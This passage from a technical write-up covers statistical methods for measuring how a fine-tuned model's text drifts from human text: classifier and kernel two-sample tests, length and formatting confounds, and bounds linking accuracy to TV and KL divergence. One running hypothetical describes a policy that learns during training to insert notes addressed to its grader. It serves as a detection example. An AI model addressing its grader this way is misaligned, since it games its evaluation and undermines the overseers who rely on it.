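To reach the same power, however, the accuracy test needs at least 1.77 times as many texts as Hotelling's test, which measures the distance between the two sample means directly. Kim and colleagues found that the accuracy test's relative efficiency was 1/√π, or 0.564. In the example above, where the accuracy test had 70 percent power, the best possible test on the same 2,000 texts would have about 98 percent. Rosenblatt and colleagues deduced a factor of 6.3 instead, but they probably relied on the 2016 version, whose power formula has the constant 1/√(2π). The inverse square of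 that constant is 2π, or about 6.3. For representations with many dimensions, 1.77 is the better figure.

The loss also depends on the shape of the data's distribution. When Kim and colleagues replaced normal distributions with ones in which extreme values are more common, the accuracy test became relatively more efficient. This makes sense, because accuracy does not depend on how extreme a value is.

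They also proved a more general result that doesn't require a linear classifier or normal data. If a classifier's true accuracy stays above chance by at least a fixed margin as the samples grow, the power of the test approaches 1. However, this result puts no limit on how many texts the test might need.

They advise using a specialized statistic when the tester can specify the expected difference in advance, and a flexible classifier when the data are highly structured and the difference is hard to specify. Drift usually fits the second case. But if the only suspected change is that training has increased the number of bulleted lists, counting them is a better test.

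### Log-odds and kernel tests

Using the classifier's log-odds instead of its accuracy can recover some of the power that accuracy loses. Cai and colleagues averaged the log-odds over the policy texts alone. Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, also subtracted the average over the human texts. With an ideal classifier, this difference estimates the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, which would be 0.54 + 0.41 = 0.95 nats for the three-response example at the start. The statistic did better than accuracy on synthetic data and handwritten digits.

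Kernel tests, like the one in the conference-paper comparison, don't need a classifier at all. That test used the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). With a function k, the kernel, that scores the similarity of two texts, it is defined by

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)$$

Suppose the kernel is 1 if both texts are bulleted lists or neither is, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that people write lists 10 percent of the time and the policy does so 50 percent of the time. Two independent human texts match with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, two independent policy texts with probability 0.5, and a mixed pair with probability 0.5. MMD² is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the policy differed from people only in its vocabulary, this kernel would give an MMD² of zero. More flexible kernels can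 in principle detect any difference, but they may need a great many texts.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* that the classifier tests are closely related to the MMD test. If the kernel is 1/4 when the classifier labels both texts "policy" and 0 otherwise, MMD equals the distance of accuracy from 1/2. If the kernel is the product of the two texts' log-odds, MMD equals the difference in average log-odds. Choosing between accuracy, log-odds and a standard kernel therefore means choosing how to measure the similarity of two texts.

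For large samples, the power of a kernel test depends mainly on √n × MMD²/σ, where σ measures the noise in the estimate. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a neural network kernel to maximize MMD²/σ, and ran the test on held-out data. Their method learns only a representation during training, then uses the test data to find where in that representation the samples differ, whereas an ordinary classifier is fixed once training ends. It had more power than the classifier tests in their experiments on simulated data, particle physics measurements and images. They didn't test it on language model outputs.

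Neither MMD nor log-odds tests are better for every kind of difference, and the tester rarely knows in advance which kind to expect. Cai and colleagues compared the two on 100-dimensional normal data. When the means differed, MMD was among the best methods, and a log-odds test with a well-chosen classifier came close to the theoretical limit. When only the correlations differed, the log-odds test with a support vector machine did better than MMD.

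Comparisons between the families can also be unfair. Hagen and Jackson (2023), in *Synthesis parameter effect detection using quantitative representations and high dimensional distribution distances*, looked for traces of manufacturing conditions in microscope images of plutonium oxide. Their classifier test needed far fewer images than MMD. For the clearest effect, where the classifier was 98 percent accurate, their formula gives about 13 images. But these counts exclude the images used to train the classifier, whereas MMD needed no training on the labels.

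Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, tried several untrained tests on human and model text. They took scientific abstracts written by people and by GPT-4 from RAID, a benchmark for detectors of AI text, and converted them into embeddings with a pretrained encoder. Their own test finds the nearest neighbors of each human text in the pooled sample and counts how many are also human. With 100 texts from each source and one neighbor per text, the expected count is 100 × 99/199, or about 50, if the two sources have the same distribution. A much higher count means that the human texts cluster together.

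Most of the tests, including MMD, rarely missed the difference at moderate sample sizes. However, ASK-NN's false alarm rate on these embeddings could differ from the intended 5 percent when its p-value came from the theoretical normal approximation. When Zakharov and colleagues obtained the p-value by shuffling labels instead, the false alarm rate stayed close to 5 percent and the test kept its power. For any test statistic computed on text embeddings, shuffling is safer than relying on a large-sample approximation of the null distribution.

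The good detection rates are less informative, because GPT-4 abstracts were easy to detect in this embedding space. Two neighboring checkpoints could be much harder to tell apart. The best test also depended on the type of difference. On simulated data with 250 points per sample, MMD and Hotelling's test were best at detecting a shift in the mean, and ASK-NN was best at detecting a change in variance.

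### How text length adds evidence

A long response gives a classifier more to work with than a short one. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, worked out how evidence accumulates when a detector sees n independent texts that all come from the same source. For a single text, no detector can have an AUROC above

$$\tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$$

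where TV is the total variation distance between human and model text. If TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.595. A set of n texts has its own, larger total variation distance, which approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. To reach a given AUROC, the number of texts required is on the order of 1/TV². The same reasoning applies to the sentences of one long text, except that they aren't independent. In the model that Chakraborty and colleagues use for dependent text, the required number rises with the strength of the dependence and the number of sentences on each topic.

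Longer texts reduce the number of samples a test needs, but not the total amount of writing. Suppose a classifier identifies the source of a single sentence 53.5 percent of the time, and each further sentence adds independent, normally distributed evidence of the same strength. Its accuracy on 20-sentence texts would be about 65 percent. By the power formula, a test would need about 1,260 single sentences or about 64 long texts, which contain about 1,280 sentences. Sentences in a real text share a topic and an author, so long texts would require somewhat more writing in total. Longer responses mainly help when the number of prompts or human authors is limited.

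The experiments agree that more text makes detection easier, but some of the numbers look too good. Chakraborty and colleagues had language models continue the openings of news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. With OpenAI's ready-made RoBERTa detectors and a commercial one, AUROC rose from around 50 percent to 90 percent as the texts got longer. Paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15 percent, but longer texts were still easier to detect.

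They also estimated the AUROC of the best possible detector from the frequencies of word sequences, and found that it rose from 58 percent for single words to 97 percent for sequences of six. The 97 percent figure is probably inflated, because most six-word sequences occur only once in a few hundred passages, so even two samples of human text would appear to have almost nothing in common.

In another experiment, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised AUROC from 73 to 97 percent. Under the normal model in the previous example, two independent texts would raise it only to about 81 percent. The larger increase may have occurred because some passages appeared in both training and test pairs, which can happen if the pairs are formed before the data are split.

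### When the difference is rare

Suppose a policy learns during training to add a note addressed to the grader, which people never do, and 2 percent of its outputs contain one. The other 98 percent look exactly like human text. The best classifier labels a text "policy" if it contains the note and "human" otherwise. It correctly labels 2 percent of the policy texts and all of the human texts, so its accuracy is (0.02 + 1)/2, or 51 percent. According to the table, an accuracy test would need about 15,500 held-out texts to detect this difference reliably.

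Someone who simply read 150 policy samples would see at least one instance with probability

$$1-0.98^{150}\approx 0.95$$

Detecting a behavior that appears in one output per thousand with the same probability takes about 3,000 samples, while the accuracy test would need around 6 million. The sample size on the order of 1/TV² that Chakraborty and colleagues give is therefore a worst case. For a TV of 0.02, it is 2,500 texts before any constant factor, but 150 are usually enough when the difference is something people never write.

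Accuracy does so badly here because a trained classifier's probabilities for ordinary texts will be scattered around one half. Its guesses about them are close to random, and this noise obscures the signal from the few informative texts. Log-odds reduce the problem, but the classifier still has to learn the behavior, and 1,000 policy texts in the training set would contain only about 20 examples of it.

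Once someone has noticed the behavior, counting it directly takes far fewer texts, 680 instead of 15,500. In 340 fresh texts from each source, the behavior is expected to appear about seven times in the policy's texts and never in the human ones. Five instances from the policy and none from people give a one-sided p-value of about 0.03, and the chance of seeing at least five is about 80 percent. The count must use fresh samples because almost any batch of text contains some oddity that is more common in one source by chance.

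Someone reading the samples will notice a note to the grader but could easily miss a slight increase in invented citations. It can also be hard to show that people never do something. If 1,000 human texts contain no instance, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent.

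## Removing differences in topic, length and format

A classifier two-sample test responds to any difference between its two samples. If people and the policy wrote about different subjects, for example, the distributions differ, but only because of how the tester collected the samples. Such differences are *confounds*. Larger samples don't help, because they make the test better at detecting the confound.

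### What length alone can do

Suppose the logarithm of text length follows a normal distribution in both samples, with the same spread, and the two means are δ standard deviations apart. With equal numbers from each source, the best rule based on length alone puts the cutoff halfway between the means. A text then falls on the correct side with probability

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi(\delta/2)$$

If the mean log-lengths of human and policy texts differ by half a standard deviation, a classifier that uses only length reaches 60 percent accuracy. If they differ by a full standard deviation, it reaches 69 percent. The corresponding AUROCs are 0.64 and 0.76, from Φ(δ/√2), where δ is the difference in standard deviations. These differences in length are modest. If log-length has a standard deviation of 0.6, the typical policy text is 35 percent longer than the typical human text in the first case and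 82 percent longer in the second. By the power formula, a test would need only 150 held-out texts to detect the first difference reliably and about 40 to detect the second, even if the policy wrote exactly like people in every other way.

### A comparison with mismatched sources

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, asked whether RLHF makes a model's text easier to detect. They compared the base model Llama-7B with versions of it after SFT and after further training with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization). For question answering, they trained their own models on StackExchange data. For instruction following, they used ready-made models from AlpacaFarm, whose SFT demonstrations came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

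They then gave 100 model texts and 100 human texts to each of two existing detectors. Fast-DetectGPT relies on how probable a text is to a language model and needs no labeled examples. GPTZero is a commercial detector that learned from labeled texts. The AUROCs were:

| Task | Detector | Base model | After SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
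| Instruction following | GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Question answering | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Question answering | GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On instruction following, each stage of training seems to have moved the model further from human text, but these AUROCs mix authorship with topic. The human texts were expert answers to biomedical research questions from PubMedQA, while the models responded to everyday requests from AlpacaFarm, such as one to explain badminton. Medical prose and an explanation of badminton may differ in how predictable they are, whoever writes them. On question answering, where the human answers came from the same source as the questions, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.84.

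The mismatch in topic can't easily explain the rise by itself, because it was much the same for all three models. Length is a more likely explanation, since both detectors did better on longer outputs. After SFT, the instruction-following outputs were about three times as long as the base model's, and PPO made them longer still. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model replied in six words, while the PPO model wrote a paragraph that also covered watering and sunlight. Xu and Zubiaga also report that the share of distinct word sequences fell from 0.42 to 0.18, but that share tends to fall in any text as it gets longer.

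Some of the rise may still be real drift. AlpacaFarm's demonstrations taught the model to imitate another model, while the StackExchange answers came from people, so the two tasks could have moved in opposite directions. The design can't separate these explanations. The rise of 0.23 is far too large to be noise, since the standard errors with 100 texts from each source are roughly 0.02 to 0.04. The fall of 0.07 is only about two standard errors.

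### Using the same prompts

The first remedy is to have people and the policy respond to the same prompts. If human answers to suitable prompts don't exist, the tester can give the policy the opening of each human text and ask it to continue. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez et al., 2026) used only continuations, generated from the first 30 words of each human text. Using continuations keeps the topics close, but continuing someone else's article is an odd task for a model trained to be an assistant, and its drift there may differ from its drift in ordinary use.

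When all sources respond to the same prompts, a classifier has to rely on how each one responds. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave four instruction-tuned models the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each response. Its accuracy was 96.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On responses to prompts from three other datasets, its accuracy was between 89.9 and 98.9 percent. Testing on other prompt datasets is also useful for human and policy text, because a classifier that does well only on the dataset it trained on has probably learned something about that dataset.

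### Matching or cutting length

There are several ways to equalize length, and each has a drawback.

The tester can ask the policy for a certain length. When Sun and colleagues told the models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3 to 93.0 percent. But the instruction changes the prompt, so the test measures how the policy writes under a word limit.

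Another option is to select texts of similar length. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, paired each human answer with a model answer within 20 percent of its word count. Length could still be a usable cue within that tolerance. If every model answer were 20 percent longer than its human partner, length alone would give 56 percent accuracy with the spread assumed above. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) used a tighter limit, keeping only texts of 466 to 489 words, the middle half of the human range. They did this because their measure, how much a file-compression program can shrink a text, depends on length. Their results also held on the full dataset.

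Selection can make the policy sample unrepresentative. If a policy writes more than 300 words nine times out of ten and people rarely do, the matched sample will consist mostly of the policy's shortest answers. Cutting every text to its first 100 or 200 tokens avoids most of this problem and treats every checkpoint alike. It also leaves enough text for the classifier. Sun and colleagues found that a single token was enough for about 50 percent accuracy on the instruction-tuned models, and that accuracy leveled off at around 256 tokens. However, the classifier can no longer detect drift in how the policy ends its responses.

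Trimming texts to equal length can create a new cue. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes trimming both texts in a pair to the length of the shorter one. The shorter text then keeps its natural ending, while the longer one usually stops mid-sentence. If the policy tends to write more than people, the classifier can recognize the policy's text by its abrupt ending. Cutting both texts somewhat below the shorter length removes this cue.

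Detectors can mistake human text for a model's because it is short, as well as because it is long. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, a detector wrongly flagged 26.9 percent of 50-word human excerpts as AI-written because they were short. Training on texts with better-matched lengths reduced this to 13.2 percent.

Controlling for length doesn't always shrink the measured difference. *Beyond checkmate* (2025) compared the introductions, bodies and conclusions of human and model texts. The two kinds of text at first looked most alike in their bodies, because the bodies were longer, but with length held fixed they differed most there. A tester therefore can't assume that an uncontrolled result is an upper limit on drift.

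### Removing formatting

A classifier can separate human from model text by formatting differences that a reader wouldn't notice. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of human and model-written scientific text. In the three collections of abstracts from arXiv, a repository of research papers, the human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, while most of the model abstracts had no line breaks. In one of these collections, labeling a text as human if it contained a double space was 99 percent accurate.

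The remedy is to convert both samples to the same format before training the classifier. Voznyuk and Grabovoy replaced line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and curly quotes and long dashes with plain ones. The tester should do this even if the classifier seems unlikely to notice such details, because its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, determines whether it can. RoBERTa's tokenizer preserves line breaks and repeated spaces, while DeBERTa-v3's discards them. On one set of arXiv abstracts, RoBERTa scored 0.997 on macro-F1, a measure close to accuracy when the classes are balanced, and DeBERTa-v3 scored 0.711. Someone comparing two drift measurements could easily mistake a gap like that for a difference between policies.

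RoBERTa had learned little from the arXiv abstracts besides the formatting difference. On four collections without that difference, it did no better than a classifier that gives every text the same label. Its average score on those collections rose from 0.333 to 0.652 after it was trained on normalized text.

Markdown is harder to handle than whitespace because headings, bold text and lists are part of how a model responds. Sun and colleagues replaced all the words in each response with a placeholder and kept only the Markdown. A classifier could still identify the source model 77.7 percent of the time for instruction-tuned models, but only 38.5 percent of the time for the corresponding base models, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Most of these formatting differences therefore appeared after pretraining, so removing the Markdown would also remove a real effect of fine-tuning.

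### Checking what is left

After matching, the tester can check whether the confounds are gone by training a *nuisance-only classifier*, which uses only the features the tester wants to rule out, such as word count and the rate of line breaks. If the matching worked, the classifier's AUROC should be close to 0.5.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy ran a broader version of this check on their ten collections, using a logistic regression on 27 features such as length, punctuation and average word length. None of the features revealed which words a text contained. These are six of the collections:

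| Collection | Formatting only (AUROC) | Length only (AUROC) | All 27 features (macro-F1) | All 27, normalized text (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval24 arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.503 | 0.997 | 0.729 |
| COLING25 arXiv abstracts | 0.943 | 0.613 | 0.951 | 0.752 |
| M4 peer reviews | 0.822 | 0.780 | 0.959 | 0.954 |
| IDMGSP paper introductions | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| GPABench2 computer science abstracts | 0.547 | 0.596 | 0.940 | 0.938 |
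| CHEAT abstracts | 0.519 | 0.669 | 0.833 | 0.831 |

Length barely separated model text from human text in the first collection, but it separated them fairly well in the peer reviews, where the AUROC of 0.78 is what a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations would produce. The last two rows show why the list of nuisance features should be short. Formatting was nearly useless there, but the 27 features together did well, mainly because the models' average word length differed from that of the human writers. This is a difference in style, so a tester who treated it as a nuisance would underestimate the drift.

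Papers should report the main classifier's result next to the nuisance-only one. If the nuisance features alone give an AUROC of 0.76 and the full classifier gets 0.78, there is little evidence of any other difference. If they give 0.52, they can't account for the 0.78 on their own. But the gap between the two scores doesn't measure the remaining drift, because the nuisance features overlap with other cues.

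A tester can also edit the texts and check whether the classifier's output changes. Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the line breaks in model-written arXiv abstracts to match those in human-written ones, leaving the words unchanged. As a control, they applied the models' own formatting in the same way. One public detector's average "machine-written" score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.20 to 0.27 more with the human formatting than with the control.

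A *human-against-human control* measures how easily the same classifier separates two human corpora from different sources. It shows how much discriminability a change of source can produce when no model is involved, whereas the random split of one human corpus described earlier checks the pipeline for errors. For the instruction-following comparison, the natural control would compare PubMedQA answers with human answers to everyday requests. If Fast-DetectGPT gave an AUROC of 0.8 between those, the 0.80 after SFT would be unremarkable. The control should use the same sample sizes and training procedure as the main test, since both affect accuracy.

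### Restricting the features

The tester can leave the texts unchanged and choose a *feature map* (a fixed way of turning each text into numbers) that excludes the unwanted differences. The test then compares the two sources using only those numbers.

El Attar and colleagues tested how well such features carry over to new domains and models. They computed 284 linguistic features for texts from 30 models and 10 domains, such as news, reviews and stories, and trained a linear classifier on them. On new texts from the same models and domains, its AUROC was 0.969 and its macro-F1 was 0.83. On four new domains with text from GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol, its macro-F1 was 0.81. Three measures of lexical richness, which describe how varied a text's vocabulary is, contributed most to this performance. Without them, macro-F1 on the new domains and models fell to 0.58. With only those three, it rose to 0.89,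 so many of the other 281 features apparently reflected patterns that held only for particular domains or models.

This makes lexical richness a good candidate for a small feature map, but even a small map can still reflect text length. The ratio of distinct words to total words, a common measure of richness, falls as a text grows. El Attar and colleagues' full feature set also included raw counts of tokens and sentences. A tester who wants to exclude length has to drop such counts and calculate richness over a fixed number of words.

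### Conditional two-sample tests

Sometimes the samples already exist and the tester can't match them. The tester can then use a conditional two-sample test, which checks whether people and the fine-tuned model write alike when background variables, called covariates, have the same values. Covariates can include the topic of the prompt and the length of the text.

The classifier version in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* weights each human text by r(x), the density ratio of policy to human texts for its covariates x. It uses these weights both to train the classifier and to calculate its accuracy:

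$$\tfrac12\Big(\Pr(\text{policy text labeled “policy”})+\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\big[r(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{labeled “human”}\}\big]\Big)$$

Suppose 75 percent of human texts are short and 25 percent are long, while the policy's proportions are the reverse. A classifier that labels every long text "policy" and every short text "human" has an unweighted accuracy of 75 percent. Correcting for length gives each short human text a weight of 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, and each long one a weight of 0.75/0.25, or 3. The classifier still labels 75 percent of the policy texts correctly, but the short human texts, which it also labels correctly, now make up only 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25 of the total human weight. Its weighted accuracy is (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5, which is chance.

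Weighting makes averages less precise even when it works. In this example, the few long human texts count so heavily that a weighted average of 1,000 human texts is only about as precise as an unweighted average of 430.

The method also needs assumptions. The same paper proves that if a covariate is continuous, a test that keeps its false alarm rate at 5 percent for every pair of distributions has at most 5 percent power against any difference. Roughly speaking, no two texts have exactly the same covariate values, so a sufficiently intricate dependence on the covariates could explain any difference between the sources. A useful test has to rule out such cases, usually by assuming that the density ratio is well behaved and that the tester can estimate it accurately.

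Weighting also requires the two sources to overlap. If no person in the sample wrote more than 400 words, weighting can't show how people would have written 600. Xu and Zubiaga's instruction-following data probably don't overlap enough for weighting to fix the comparison, because few everyday requests resemble a biomedical research question.

Poor overlap between the groups can make the test nearly useless even when some overlap remains. In one simulation with ten covariates, a real difference between the groups and a sample size of 2,000, the classifier test had 99 percent power when the density ratio was bounded, but 9 percent when the ratio could become arbitrarily large. Small samples caused false alarms. With a bounded ratio and no real difference, the test rejected equality 21.6 percent of the time at a sample size of 200 and 6.4 percent at 2,000, compared with an intended rate of 5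 percent.

These experiments compared single numbers, such as the prices of diamonds, and the method could perform worse on whole texts. The paper's other approach avoids estimating the density ratio and instead tests whether a text's source is independent of its content given the covariates. It worked better when overlap was poor, but its results varied widely depending on the independence test used.

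For a simple covariate like length, a cruder method is probably safer. The tester sorts the texts into narrow length groups, each containing both sources, and shuffles labels only within groups. This keeps length differences between groups from lowering the p-value, but not differences within a group. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) sorted texts by length and found human and model texts partly separated in every group, which gives some reason to expect a detectable difference to remain after such grouping.

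### When matching removes real drift

Fine-tuning often changes the length of a model's answers directly, so controlling for length can remove part of the drift the test is meant to measure. If training rewards long answers and the model learns to pad, a length-matched test would hide the padding, just as stripping Markdown would hide a new tendency to answer everything in bullet points.

The tester should always equalize the prompt, its topic and the file format of the human corpus, because the policy has no effect on them. Length, lists and tone are part of the response, so it is best to run the test both with and without controlling for them. If the AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.90 during training but stays at 0.70 when lengths are matched, the new drift is mostly in length. If it rises in both tests, the policy has changed in other ways too.

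Some differences in length and format are hard to interpret because the human writers faced constraints that the policy did not. People write short texts on a site with a 500-character limit, and they don't produce bold headings in a plain text box. Their texts don't show what they would have written under the policy's conditions. The best solution is to collect human answers under those conditions. Without such answers, the controlled result is safer evidence of drift, and the uncontrolled result needs an explicit warning.

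### Which people wrote the human corpus

Human text comes from many distributions, and a small human corpus may cover only a small part of that range. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang et al., 2025) measured distances between texts in an embedding space. On one dataset, the average distance was 0.47 between two human texts and 0.30 between two model texts. On another, where the model texts included edits meant to fool detectors, the averages were 0.87 and 0.19. In that second dataset, human texts were on average slightly closer to model texts, at 0.79, than to each other. A classifier may still separate the two, because tightly clustered model texts can be easy to pick out even when human texts are spread widely around them.

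Zeng and colleagues also proved that a classifier can do nearly perfectly on a narrow human sample and much worse on a wider one. Their theorem concerns excess loss, which is how much worse a classifier does than the best possible one. For some classifiers, the excess loss on the wider population is more than 0.9q(D + 1) times a bound on the excess loss in training, where q is the proportion of human texts and D measures how much the narrow sample differs from the population. If half the texts are human and the human sample is drawn evenly from 1 percent of all human writing, D is 99 and the factor is 45. The theorem shows only that such classifiers exist, and ordinary training may not produce one. But real detectors make errors of this type. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), detectors wrongly flagged 16.95 percent of human-written Wikipedia texts when tested outside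 their training domain.

Anyone measuring drift should say which people the human corpus represents and keep their proportions fixed. Suppose half the corpus consists of forum posts and half of encyclopedia articles, and the policy writes only encyclopedia articles, all of them flawless. A classifier that labels every article "policy" and every post "human" is right about all of the policy's texts and half of the human ones, so its accuracy is 75 percent even though no policy text looks unusual. That result may be worth knowing if the policy should cover both styles, but if it should write only articles, the forum posts don't belong in the corpus. Reporting a separate result for each human source shows which case applies.

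### Human text that may not be human

Text collected after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 may contain AI writing. Kobak and colleagues analyzed 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that 13.5 percent of papers from 2024 were written with help from a language model (cited in Voznyuk and Grabovoy).

AI text in the human corpus usually makes drift look smaller. If a fraction c of the "human" texts are indistinguishable from the policy's, the AUROC's distance from 0.5 shrinks to 1 − c times its true value. With 13.5 percent contamination, a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear as 0.85. The actual effect would often be milder, because a person who uses a model to polish an abstract still writes much of it, and the model may differ from the policy. Contamination is a more serious problem when the tester refreshes the corpus every year, because as the share of AI text grows, the policy will seem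 to become more human even if it hasn't changed.

The usual precaution is to use older text. Hadad and colleagues took only Reddit posts from before 2018, and *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) used Wikipedia as it stood in January 2020 and Amazon reviews from 2018. Older text introduces a confound, because text from 2018 contains no references to the events or products of 2026, and a classifier can pick up on such references. Choosing prompts that don't depend on the date reduces this problem. Older text is also more likely to be in the policy's training data.

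If the same source has texts from before and after 2022, a human-against-human test between the two periods gives an idea of how much has changed. A low AUROC suggests that neither contamination nor shifting topics is a large problem. A high AUROC means the choice of period will affect the measured drift, though it doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

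## Turning classifier accuracy into a distance

A p-value depends on the number of texts as well as on how different they are, so it does not measure drift. Suppose a classifier labels 51 percent of held-out texts correctly. With 400 texts the p-value is about 0.34, and with 40,000 it is about 0.00003, although the policy is equally far from human text in both cases. Comparing checkpoints requires a measure of how large the difference is, and accuracy is a good starting point.

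### Accuracy and total variation distance

Write P for the distribution of human text, Q for the policy, and A for the set of texts that a classifier labels "policy". The classifier is right about a share Q(A) of the policy's texts and a share 1 − P(A) of the human ones. With equal numbers from each source,

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\,Q(A)+\tfrac12\big(1-P(A)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(Q(A)-P(A)\big)$$

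Since TV is the largest value that Q(A) − P(A) can take, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. The classifier that achieves it labels a text "policy" whenever the policy is more likely than people to write that text. In the three-response example at the start, it labels bulleted lists "policy" and all paragraphs "human", which is correct for 50 percent of the policy's responses and 90 percent of the human ones. Its accuracy is therefore 70 percent, as the formula gives for a TV of 0.40.

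A trained classifier usually falls short of the best one, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound:

$$\mathrm{TV}\ \ge\ 2\times\text{accuracy}-1$$

An accuracy of 80 percent means TV is at least 0.6. An accuracy of 55 percent means it is at least 0.1, but the true distance could still be close to 1 if the classifier has missed the main difference. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) uses classification error in this way to audit generated data. AUROC also gives a lower bound on TV. Rearranging the limit that Chakraborty and colleagues derived for single texts gives TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)), so an AUROC of 0.90 implies a TV of at least 0.55.

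These bounds apply to a classifier's true accuracy, which a finite test set only estimates. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, add the accuracy on human texts to the accuracy on policy texts and subtract 1. To allow for sampling error, they then subtract 1.645 standard errors, which gives a lower bound with 95 percent confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 70 percent of 200 human texts and 80 percent of 200 policy texts correctly. The estimate is 0.50 and its standard error is 0.043, so TV is at least 0.43 with 95 percent confidence. The method also works with unequal sample sizes.

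They also found that a cutoff of one half can be a poor choice for an imperfect classifier. In one simulation, 1 percent of the second sample came from a different distribution. With 10,000 points in each sample and the usual cutoff, a random forest classifier detected no significant difference (p = 0.65). With a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 75 points from the contaminated sample and 13 from the other (p = 0.0009). The rare note to the grader caused the same problem. Anyone who tries several cutoffs should choose one on separate data or use the corrected estimator that Michel and Näf provide.

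### What the probabilities add

With balanced data and accurate probabilities, a classifier's log-odds equal the log density ratio. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, pushes the probabilities toward accuracy because it is lowest when the classifier gives each text x a probability of Q(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)). If the training data contain four times as many policy texts as human ones, the odds are four times too high. Cai and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log of the imbalance from the log-odds, which in this example is log 4, or 1.39.

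The average cross-entropy on held-out texts bounds another distance, the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JS). Let M be an equal mixture of human and policy text. JS is the average of the KL divergences from P to M and from Q to M. Putting the ideal probabilities into the formula for cross-entropy gives

$$\text{lowest possible cross-entropy}=\log 2-\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)$$

Any other classifier has a higher expected cross-entropy, so JS is at least log 2 minus the classifier's cross-entropy. In the three-response example, the ideal cross-entropy is 0.58 and JS is 0.11 nats.

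The bound can be very loose if the classifier is overconfident. A classifier that is right 90 percent of the time but always assigns a probability of 0.9999 to its guess has a cross-entropy of 0.92, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always assigning one half. The bound on JS is then useless, even though the accuracy implies a TV of at least 0.8. Rescaling the log-odds on a validation set usually fixes the overconfidence. JS also has a maximum of log 2, so it saturates just as TV does.

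### From total variation to KL

KL divergence has no maximum, so many researchers prefer it for large differences. Accuracy can give a minimum for KL but never a maximum, because a small TV is compatible with an infinite KL. Two inequalities provide the minimum:

$$\text{Pinsker: } \mathrm{KL}\ge 2\,\mathrm{TV}^2\qquad\qquad\text{Bretagnolle-Huber: } \mathrm{KL}\ge-\log\big(1-\mathrm{TV}^2\big)$$

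Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality both apply to KL in either direction. Pinsker's cannot give a lower bound above 2 nats, because TV is at most 1. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends Bretagnolle-Huber because it remains informative however large the divergence is. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's is the tighter of the two up to 1.594 nats, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 94.6 percent.

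| Accuracy | TV at least | KL at least (Pinsker) | KL at least (Bretagnolle-Huber) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.28 | 1.02 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 1.62 | 1.66 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 1.92 | 3.23 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 1.99 | 5.52 |

An accuracy of 95 percent therefore implies at least about 1.7 nats, and 99 percent at least about 3.2. These minimums are slightly conservative. Reid and Williamson derived the tightest possible bound, which is about 2.3 nats for 95 percent and 3.9 for 99 percent.

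The true KL can be far above any of these figures. Suppose a policy writes just like people, except that every response contains a phrase that people use once in 148 replies. The KL from the policy to people is log 148, or 5 nats, and the best classifier is right 99.7 percent of the time. If people used the phrase only once in 5 × 10²¹ replies, the KL would be 50 nats and the accuracy would be practically 100 percent. On 200 held-out texts, half from each source, the best classifier would get a perfect score about half the time at 5 nats and practically always at 50, so a perfect score is consistent with both.

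This is *saturation*, where discriminability is near its maximum and further drift no longer changes it. Long responses saturate easily because KL adds up over tokens. At an average of 0.1 nats per token, the policy is 5 nats from human text after 50 tokens and 50 nats after 500.

### A limit on certifying large divergences

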